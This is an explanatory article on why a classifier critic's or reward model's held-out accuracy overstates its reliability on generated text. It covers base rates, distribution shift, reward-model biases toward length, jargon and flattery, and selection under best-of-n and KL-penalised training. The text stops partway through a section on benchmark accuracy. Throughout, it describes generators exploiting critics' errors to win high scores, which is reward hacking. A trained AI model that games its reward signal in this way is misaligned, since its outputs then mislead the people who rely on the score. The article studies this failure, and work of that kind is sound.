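# Why held-out accuracy overstates a classifier critic's reliability on generated text

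## What a classifier critic is and what its test score reports

A classifier critic is a trained model that scores text written by another model, called the generator. The generator is a language model that takes a prompt, such as a question or an article to summarise, and produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers want human judgements of these responses, but a training run can produce far more responses than anyone could read. So they collect a limited number of human judgements, train the critic to predict them, and then use its predictions in place of human judgements.

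*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out this arrangement as a research programme. A user gives feedback, and a reward model learns from it and then supplies the training signal to the system that acts. The plan assumes that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that machine learning models tend to perform poorly outside their training distribution, though they did not think this contradicted the first assumption. This weakness is the main concern for a critic, because it has to score whatever text the generator produces.

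Take a generator that answers school mathematics problems in worked steps, and a critic that accepts or rejects each answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built a pair of this kind. They trained a generator for two passes over a set of problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it, and labelled every solution correct or incorrect. On those labelled solutions they trained a separate model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. A developer can turn that probability into a verdict by picking a threshold, for example accepting everything at 0.5 or above. (Whether a stated 0.9 really means nine chances in ten is a question of calibration.)

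The labels in this example only approximate human judgement. Cobbe and colleagues marked a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, even if the reasoning was broken and the answer was right by luck. A teacher reading the steps would fail such a solution. In what follows, a "good" answer is one that a careful human reader would pass, so a critic trained on answer matching has some error against that standard from the start.

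### Scoring one text, or comparing two

The verifier scores each text on its own. Its training loss is binary cross-entropy, which for a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a label $z$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) is

$$-\left[\,z\log p_\theta(x,y) + (1-z)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x,y)\big)\right],$$

where $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the critic's probability that the response is good and $\theta$ stands for the critic's adjustable parameters. A probability of 0.9 on a good answer costs about 0.1. The same 0.9 on a bad answer costs 2.3, so training pushes hardest against confident mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues by default had the verifier make a prediction after every token rather than once at the end, but the label was the same for the whole solution.

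For other tasks an absolute label is awkward. People may struggle to say whether a summary is good and still find it easy to say which of two is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore showed labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and trained a reward model on their choices. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

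Here $x$ is the prompt (the post), $y_c$ is the summary the labeller chose, and $y_r$ is the one the labeller rejected. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns each summary a single score, $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ converts a difference in scores, $d$, into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen summary scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen summary scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

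The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives it by giving each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and assuming that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ turns that fraction into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, and fitting the scores $r_i$ by maximum likelihood gives the loss above.

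A pairwise reward model's loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and a raw score has no inherent pass mark. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Using such a model as an accept-or-reject critic still requires choosing a threshold, preferably with texts that have been labelled individually. Accuracy is also measured differently. A classifier's accuracy is the share of texts it labels correctly, while a pairwise model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred text the higher score, for which random guessing gets 50%.

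In reinforcement learning, "critic" often refers instead to a value function, a model that predicts the reward still to come from a half-finished output. Lambert distinguishes a value function from a verifier like the one in the example by how each is trained. The value function learns from the output the generator produces during training, while the verifier learns from a fixed set of labels.

### What the held-out set measures

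Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says the whole field depends on "one simple trick", which is to split the data into a training set and a test set. The developer may do anything with the training set. The test set, also called the held-out set, is not used in training, and held-out accuracy is the share of its examples that the critic judges correctly. Cobbe and colleagues divided their 8,500 problems into 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Stiennon and colleagues kept back about 5% of 123,169 posts for validation.

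The split is meant to detect memorisation, because a critic that has only stored its training answers will do well on them and badly on new ones. The training and test sets must not be too similar, which is a reason to divide by problem rather than by solution. With 100 solutions to each problem, dividing by solution would put some solutions to a problem in the training set and near-copies of them in the test set.

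If the split is random, both parts are samples from the same source, and held-out accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy on new examples from that source. The estimate has ordinary sampling error, so a score of 88% on 1,000 independent examples has a margin of about plus or minus two percentage points. Collecting 100,000 examples would shrink the margin to about 0.2 points, but the examples would still come from the same source.

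That source includes the problems, the labelling rule and the generator that wrote the answers. In the running example, the generator was stopped after two passes over the data and sampled at one particular setting. Replacing it with a newer generator changes the mixture of mistakes, as well as the style and length of the answers. This difference between the texts the critic was trained and tested on and the texts it now scores is called distribution shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* warns that a model can do very well on its test set and then fail badly once the data change. A random split doesn't reveal this problem, because both halves share the old source's peculiarities.

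### Counting the errors

Suppose the critic scores 1,000 held-out answers that people have also labelled. The counts here are invented.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans judge good | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Humans judge bad | 70 | 330 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. Here the critic correctly passed 550 good answers and correctly failed 330 bad ones, so its accuracy is 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. The 70 bad answers it passed are false accepts, and the 50 good answers it failed are false rejects. The base rate of good answers is their share of the whole set, which is 60%.

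Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but most users don't consider them equally bad. A false reject discards a good answer, which the generator can usually replace, while a false accept sends a bad answer to a reader or into a training set. False accepts can also be measured against two different totals. The critic passes 70 of the 400 bad answers, a false-accept rate of 17.5%. Those 70 make up about 11% of the 620 answers it accepts, which is the error rate for someone who sees only accepted answers.

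The base rate also determines how well a useless critic can score. A critic that accepted every answer would be 60% accurate on this table. On a set where nine answers in ten are good, it would be 90% accurate, which is higher than the real critic's accuracy here. Varoquaux notes in slides on classification metrics that accuracy is uninformative when one class dominates. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

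### Three uses, and the texts each one produces

The simplest use of a critic is to filter a generator's output, where the developer keeps the texts the critic accepts and discards the rest. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the accepted texts follow exactly the generator's original probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. In Dymetman's toy case, a model has five possible outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. After filtering, those three have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions to one another as before.

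Filtering selects which texts to keep without changing the generator, so the next batch the critic scores resembles the last one. Any bad text among those kept is a false accept. If the developer then trains the generator on the accepted texts, later batches will contain more texts like them, including more like the bad ones.

In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes $n$ responses to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one the critic scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues did this with $n = 100$. The generator does not change, and the critic still scores its ordinary output. But readers see only text from the extreme top of the critic's scores, which is far from typical of that output.

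KL divergence puts a number on how far. For a new distribution $q$ and a starting distribution $p$ over responses to a prompt $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over texts drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text is under $q$ than under $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Many papers give the divergence for best-of-n as exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which for $n=100$ is about 3.6. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large $n$ becomes, the most that selection can do is return the good one every time, and the true divergence never passes $\log 2$, about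 0.69. The formula is close to exact when repeats among the $n$ samples are unlikely, as they often are with long answers.

The third use, reinforcement learning, changes the generator itself. It writes responses, the critic scores them, an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, and the cycle repeats. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the critic's score alone as the reward. They subtracted a penalty:

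$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

$\pi$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the generator's own outputs, is the generator's KL divergence from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs from moving too far from those the reward model was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives the second reason, and adds that without a penalty the generator can collapse onto narrow, high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

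The penalised objective has a known optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives it as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The starting model plays the part of a prior belief and the critic's score plays the part of evidence. With $\beta=1$, one extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, and a small scoring error becomes a very large change in what the generator writes.

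For a critic that returns only accept (1) or reject (0), the optimum lies between the starting model and the filtered distribution. In Dymetman's toy case, the starting model puts half its probability on accepted outputs. The optimum puts 73% there at $\beta=1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.25$, and it approaches the filtered distribution as $\beta$ goes to zero. Dymetman argues that real training tends to miss this target because a network usually can't represent the filtered distribution exactly. Among the distributions it can represent, the best under a weak penalty is the one with the highest acceptance rate, even if nearly all its probability is on one output. In Dymetman's example, a candidate that puts 0.88 on a single accepted answer scores higher, at a small enough $\beta$, than one that closely resembles the filtered distribution but has 7% of its output rejected. If that single answer is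 a false accept, the critic is wrong about most of what it scores.

Use of the penalty is changing. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) still describes it as a key ingredient of training from human feedback, but notes work that argues for dropping it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents omit it. Lambert explains that those recipes take their reward from a checking function, which is much less prone to exploitation than a reward model, so the explanation doesn't apply to a learned critic.

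### The gap

Write $c(x,y)$ for the critic's verdict on a response and $h(x,y)$ for the human label, bearing in mind that people sometimes disagree and the label is then whatever the labelling procedure settles on. Let $D$ be the source of the critic's dataset, $P$ the prompts now in use, and $\pi_t$ the generator after $t$ steps of training. The quantity of interest is

$$\text{gap}_t = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[c(x,y)=h(x,y)\big] \;-\; \Pr_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_t}\big[c(x,y)=h(x,y)\big].$$

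The first term is accuracy on the test distribution, which the held-out set estimates. The second is the critic's agreement with human labels on the generator's current outputs. If that agreement were 75% for the critic in the table, the gap would be 13 percentage points. The gap would be negative for a generator whose answers were unusually easy to judge. Under best-of-n, the second term should use the selected responses, because only those reach a reader and agreement on them can differ from agreement on all $n$.

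After the critic is trained, the first term stays fixed, but the second can change with every update to the generator. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* draws a matching distinction in a later chapter between overfitting and over-optimization. Overfitting shows up as a falling score on held-out data. In over-optimization, the generator gets better at earning the critic's score, but that score no longer matches what people want. Rerunning the critic on its old held-out set would give the same 88% throughout the generator's training. Estimating the second term requires new human labels on text from the current generator.

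## Three causes of the gap: base rates, unfamiliar text and selection by the critic's score

A critic's accuracy is an average over texts, so it depends on which texts go into the average. Let $\mu$ be any distribution over prompts and responses, and sort the texts into types, such as short and long answers. Then

$$A(\mu)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\big[c(x,y)=h(x,y)\big]=\sum_k w_k(\mu)\,a_k(\mu),$$

where $w_k(\mu)$ is the share of texts of type $k$ and $a_k(\mu)$ is the critic's accuracy on them. Suppose a critic is right about 99% of short answers and 70% of long ones. On a test set where one answer in ten is long, its accuracy is 96%. For a generator that writes long answers seven times in ten, it is 79%. The critic is the same in both cases, and it has as many accuracies as there are distributions to average over.

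*From Approximation to Emergence* writes this for any predictor $f$ as

$$\mathcal{R}_Q(f)=\mathcal{R}_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the expected error, $P$ the training distribution, $Q$ the distribution in use, and $\Delta$ the price of moving from one to the other. For reward models the book defines a *reward-model generalization gap*, the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized generator's outputs. As a difference, it is

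$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[\ell_{\text{pref}}(\hat r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell_{\text{pref}}(\hat r)\big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward model, $\ell_{\text{pref}}$ is its loss on a preference label, $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is whatever generated the labelled comparisons, and $\pi_t$ is the generator being optimized. If the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the expression becomes a difference of accuracies like $\text{gap}_t$ above.

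To see where the gap comes from, change the test distribution into the one in use one step at a time. Let $D$ be the critic's test source and $D'$ the same source reweighted so that good texts are as common as in the generator's output. Let $\pi_0$ be the generator's ordinary output, and $S$ the texts that remain after selection by the critic's score, whether through best-of-n or through training. Then

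$$A(D)-A(S)=\underbrace{A(D)-A(D')}_{\text{base rates}}+\underbrace{A(D')-A(\pi_0)}_{\text{unfamiliar text}}+\underbrace{A(\pi_0)-A(S)}_{\text{selection}}.$$

Any of these terms can be negative. The split is only bookkeeping, but the three terms have different causes and call for different evidence.

### Base rates

Suppose a critic accepts 95% of good texts and 5% of bad ones. On a test set of 1,000 texts, half of them good, it accepts 475 good texts and 25 bad ones, so 95% of the accepted texts are good. If a generator then produces 100 good texts and 900 bad ones, the critic accepts 95 of the good texts and 45 of the bad ones. Its accuracy is still 95%, because it errs on 5% of each kind, but only 95 of the 140 accepted texts (68%) are good.

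In general, if $g$ is the base rate of good texts, $t$ the share of good texts the critic accepts and $f$ its false-accept rate, then

$$\Pr(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{g\,t}{g\,t+(1-g)\,f}.$$

This calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. A verdict of "accept" multiplies the odds that a text is good by $t/f$, which is 19 for this critic. Odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9. For 95% of the texts accepted from the weak generator to be good, the critic would need a ratio of 171, which means a false-accept rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

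A test set's base rate may not resemble the generator's. Every pair in a pairwise test set has one preferred and one rejected response, even if good responses are rare in actual use.

Drawing more responses does not get around the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of ending up with a correct answer when a system draws $N$ responses to a prompt and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. It is

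$$\frac{g\,t}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big),\qquad s=g\,t+(1-g)\,f,$$

which is the good share of accepted answers multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. For the critic above, $s=0.14$. One draw succeeds 9.5% of the time and sixteen draws succeed 62% of the time, but no number of draws gets past 68%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in code generation. Their verifier was the unit tests supplied with two collections of short programming problems, and they used a more extensive set of tests as a proxy for correctness. Solutions that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker generators. Several weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. When the researchers penalized each wrong solution that passed, the best number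 of attempts was often below ten. They point out that problems needing many attempts tend to be hard ones, where wrong solutions are most common. So the base rate varies from prompt to prompt, and the share of accepted answers that are correct is lowest on the prompts where a filter must reject the most answers. The same arithmetic applies when the filter is a learned critic instead of unit tests.

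Accuracy stayed at 95% in the example only because the two error rates were equal. The critic in the earlier table of 1,000 answers rejected 8% of good answers and accepted 17.5% of bad ones. If 10% of the answers were good rather than 60%, its accuracy would fall from 88% to 83%, and the share of its accepted answers that were good would fall from 89% to 37%. This part of the gap vanishes when the test set has the same base rate as the generator's output. It is also the easiest part to correct, because the formula needs only the new base rate, provided the two error rates still hold.

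### Unfamiliar text

The two error rates hold if the generator's good texts resemble the test set's good texts and its bad texts resemble the test set's bad ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "label shift" for a change in only the proportions of good and bad texts. A new generator can easily break the condition by making kinds of mistakes that the old one seldom made.

Suppose the critic still accepts 95% of good texts, but its false-accept rate on the weak generator's outputs is 15% instead of 5%. Of 1,000 outputs, it now accepts 95 good ones and 135 bad ones. Accuracy falls to 86%, and the share of accepted texts that are good falls to 41%.

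A critic's error rate can triple, without any change in the critic, because the generator produces a different mix of texts from the test set. Suppose the critic accepts 3% of short bad texts and 23% of long bad texts, because longer answers tended to be better in its training data and it learned to favour length. If 10% of the bad texts in the test set are long, the overall false-accept rate is $0.9\times3\%+0.1\times23\%=5\%$. If 60% of the generator's bad texts are long, the rate is $0.4\times3\%+0.6\times23\%=15\%$.

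The book uses a toy model to show how a critic comes to rely on a shortcut. Each example has a core feature that always determines the label, and a second feature that agrees with the label with probability $p_e$, where $e$ is the environment the data came from. A learner may rely on the second feature because it is easier to use. If $p_e$ is the same throughout the training data, nothing in the data shows that this feature is unreliable. A random test split has the same $p_e$, so the shortcut works as well there as it did in training.

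Some of the generator's outputs may be of a kind that the critic's dataset doesn't contain. The book proves that no method that learns only from that dataset can then guarantee low error, because two labelling rules could agree on everything in the dataset and disagree on the new texts. If a fifth of the outputs are of this kind and the critic is 95% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

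Iyengar found that the false-accept rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests, rises with the generator's accuracy. On one of the programming collections that Stroebl and colleagues used, the rate under the ordinary tests was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and this rate was 0.97. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted solutions are wrong more often, because Iyengar divides by the number of wrong solutions and the other paper divides by the number of accepted ones. Suppose a weak generator gives 10% good answers and 2% of its bad answers pass, while a strong one gives 90% good answers and 30% of its bad answers pass. If every good answer passes, about 15% of the weak generator's accepted answers are wrong, against 3% of the strong one's, because the strong generator makes far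 fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch.

Learned critics showed a milder version of this. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model on a set of competition mathematics problems, using 19 reward models as critics. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 critics. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, because the larger model's answers, both right and wrong, had scored higher. This problem is less serious than a critic's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because adjusting the threshold fixes it.

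This part of the gap disappears when the training and test data cover the kinds of text the generator writes, with enough variety that shortcuts fail during training. Adding labels on the old kind of text isn't enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited comparisons of the starting generator's outputs, a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly is generally not the best fit to later outputs.

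### Evidence that preference models use such cues

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It tested five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. It used 100 questions for each cue. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from users of a public chatbot site. The flattery questions expressed an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

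GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add the cue, and then rewrote the result to remove the cue. The study compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers themselves judged vagueness because it required expertise. The models tested were four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, and three commercial language models prompted to act as judges.

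Bharadwaj and colleagues report two numbers for each cue. Skew is how often a model prefers the version with the cue. Miscalibration, as they use the term, is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's, and it does not involve stated probabilities. It averaged 39.4% across the five cues.

The reward models' disagreement with people varied widely by cue. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. They preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people also preferred lists and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs, so a strong preference for a feature is not in itself an error. The reward models' preference for flattery was close to the human one, but the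 prompted judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

These figures are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs and the judges disagreed among themselves. Their agreement score on the length pairs, excluding ties and three-way splits, implies that they were unanimous on only about one pair in six. So another person would also have disagreed with the majority on some of the pairs where the models did. Disagreement among the judges can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where the models did worse than chance. On vagueness, the judges were unanimous more than half the time.

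Some of the cues probably come from the preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. The preference for jargon was slight, but on the controlled pairs the reward models chose the jargon version more than twice as often as people did. On those pairs, the presence of a cue had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

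Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer contained the cue. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though it rose slightly for lists and flattery. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models' general accuracy, hardly changed, even though the models' reliance on these cues had changed substantially.

Newer models still have this problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, the study compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. A critic that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer equally often with and without padding. An older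 model was no better than chance at normal lengths but did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse with padding. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models had apparently learned to penalize long answers instead.

Fein and colleagues also tested tone by putting a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Adding this hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the unhedged one higher. The models' scores also depended on how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. This is a particular problem for a critic because replacing the generator changes the style of every text at once.

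Cleaner labels alone may not prevent all of this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labeled the preference data under written principles that explicitly discourage flattery, and the reward model fitted to those labels still gave flattery a positive weight. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated cues, each carrying some real information about quality. Preference data favors longer answers partly because an answer with more content is often better. A critic that ignored length would lose accuracy on questions where people want a longer answer.

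### Selection from the top of the scores

Suppose a critic has neither of these problems and is 98% accurate on the generator's own outputs, 10% of which are good, as before. It ranks every good text above every ordinary bad one. Its only errors are on one type of bad text, which makes up 2% of the outputs and always gets the top score. These texts might be wrong solutions that end by confidently stating that the author has checked the result.

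On random outputs, this flaw lowers accuracy by two percentage points. It matters far more under best-of-n, because the critic picks the flawed type whenever at least one of the $n$ samples belongs to it, which happens with probability $1-0.98^n$. The selected text is good if no sample is of the flawed type and at least one is good, which has probability $0.98^n-0.88^n$.

| Samples drawn ($n$) | Selected text is of the flawed type | Selected text is good |
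|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 8% | 32% |
| 16 | 28% | 59% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |
| 256 | 99% | 1% |

At first, selection greatly raises the chance that the chosen text is good. That chance peaks at just under 60% at $n=17$, then falls as the critic selects the flawed type more often. At $n=64$, the critic agrees with humans on 27% of the selected texts, compared with 98% of the texts it selects from.

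Iyengar gives the general rule. Put the scores into ordered bins, and let $R_b$ be the probability that a random response scores in bin $b$ or lower, with $R$ equal to zero below the lowest bin. If $\eta_b$ is the share of correct responses within bin $b$ and ties are broken at random, the selected response is correct with probability

$$\sum_b\big(R_b^{\,n}-R_{b-1}^{\,n}\big)\,\eta_b .$$

As $n$ grows, the selected response is more likely to come from the highest bin, and the success rate approaches the share of correct responses in that bin. In the example, the top bin contains only bad texts, so the limit is zero. With another critic, the top bin could be the most reliable one. Iyengar found both patterns with a single scoring method, which combines the outputs of many weaker verifiers. On the competition mathematics problems, picking the top-scored answer gave 86% to 93% correct, compared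 with about 81% when language-model judges made the selection. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, less than a single call to one judge achieved.

A critic's top scores can mislead even if it doesn't systematically misjudge any type of text. Suppose each score is the text's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores will be about 2.5 on average, and half of that will be error. The selected text is still better than average, but by only half as much as its score suggests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

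Whether stronger selection eventually lowers quality depends on how quality and score are related among the highest-scoring texts. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and some related methods, average true quality follows one of four patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise then a fall, or a fall then a rise. They call the rise then fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows the other three. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n eventually lowers average true quality when $n$ is large, although a well-chosen $n$ can be optimal if the generator covers good responses well enough.

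### Selection through training

Reinforcement learning selects by the critic's score too, through the generator's probabilities. For a single prompt, with $p$ for the starting generator and $q$ for the trained one, the penalised objective given earlier is

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

and its optimum, so far stated without proof, is the starting distribution tilted towards high scores:

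$$q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* proves it with a Lagrange multiplier, but there is a shorter way. Taking logarithms of the formula for $q^*$ and solving for the score gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substitute this into $J$:

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)}-\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

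The first term doesn't depend on $q$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $J$ is largest only at $q=q^*$.

Now consider a type of text with probability $\varepsilon$ under the starting generator, whose score is higher than that of every other text by $\delta$. To keep the sum simple, let all the other texts score the same. Under $q^*$ the odds of the type are

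$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=7\beta$, the exponential factor is about 1,097 and the odds are 1.10 to 1. A type that the starting generator wrote once in a thousand responses makes up 52% of the trained generator's output. If the critic is wrong about that type, it is wrong about at least half of what the trained generator writes.

An advantage of $7\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.7 points of score, which under the pairwise formula gives the type a predicted win rate of two comparisons out of three. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 2.9, less than the upper bound of 3.2 for best-of-64, so a developer who watched only the KL divergence would see a moderate figure.

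*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when a KL penalty can protect against errors in the score. If a generator writes a rare text, with original probability $\varepsilon$, a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, this adds approximately $\alpha\log(\alpha/\varepsilon)$ to the KL divergence. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not correspondingly rare, the generator can produce texts with enormous errors just often enough to get a high average score while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence. Its true quality may then be no better than the starting model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal generator's true quality grow without bound.

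Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. They also searched directly for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that generating it 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results are reassuring about extreme scores on gibberish, but less so about the type of text in the example above, which needs only a modest advantage and is fluent enough for the generator to write unprompted. That type also violates the assumption that error and quality are independent, since its error is large where its quality is low. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption probably fails in practice.

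A critic that returns only accept or reject limits this effect. Every accepted text gets the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, so at the optimum the share of accepted texts that are good is the same as before training (68% in the base-rate example). A graded score gives no such guarantee. But the guarantee for accept-or-reject critics holds only at the exact optimum. If the generator collapses onto one accepted answer, as in Dymetman's example, the share can end up anywhere between 0% and 100%.

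The selection term is zero when nobody uses the score to choose among texts or to train the generator. Otherwise, a random test sample is poorly suited to detecting it. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the 2% type from the best-of-n example would produce about 20 errors. The overall accuracy of 98% doesn't show that all 20 have the highest scores in the sample, though a developer who sorted the sample by score would notice.

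Rarer types may not turn up at all. If 1,000 random texts contain no example of a type, its true share could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual 95% confidence bound of $3/m$ for a sample of size $m$. Best-of-1,000 would return a type with that share about 95% of the time, since $1-0.997^{1000}\approx0.95$. For any large $m$, finding no examples of a flaw in $m$ random texts doesn't rule out that best-of-$m$ would return it about 95% of the time. Sampling from the current generator instead of the critic's old dataset doesn't help if the sample is taken before selection.

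## Choosing a critic before training: what benchmark accuracy predicts and what it misses

The trained generator's outputs don't exist before training, so nobody can label them, and a developer choosing between critics usually has only their accuracy on fixed labelled sets. Training one generator per critic and having people compare the results would be a far better test, but it requires a full training run for every candidate. A few research groups have run this test, or simulated it, to find out how well accuracy on labelled sets predicts its results.

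### The case for accuracy

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) scored popular reward models (the critics) on a two-part benchmark, then used nine of them to train separate copies of one generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The first part of the benchmark, called Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 leading chatbots, with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. The second part has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt.

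Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a generator to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The starting generator wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the critic's top choice became the preferred response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. Users then cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine trained generators in Chatbot Arena.

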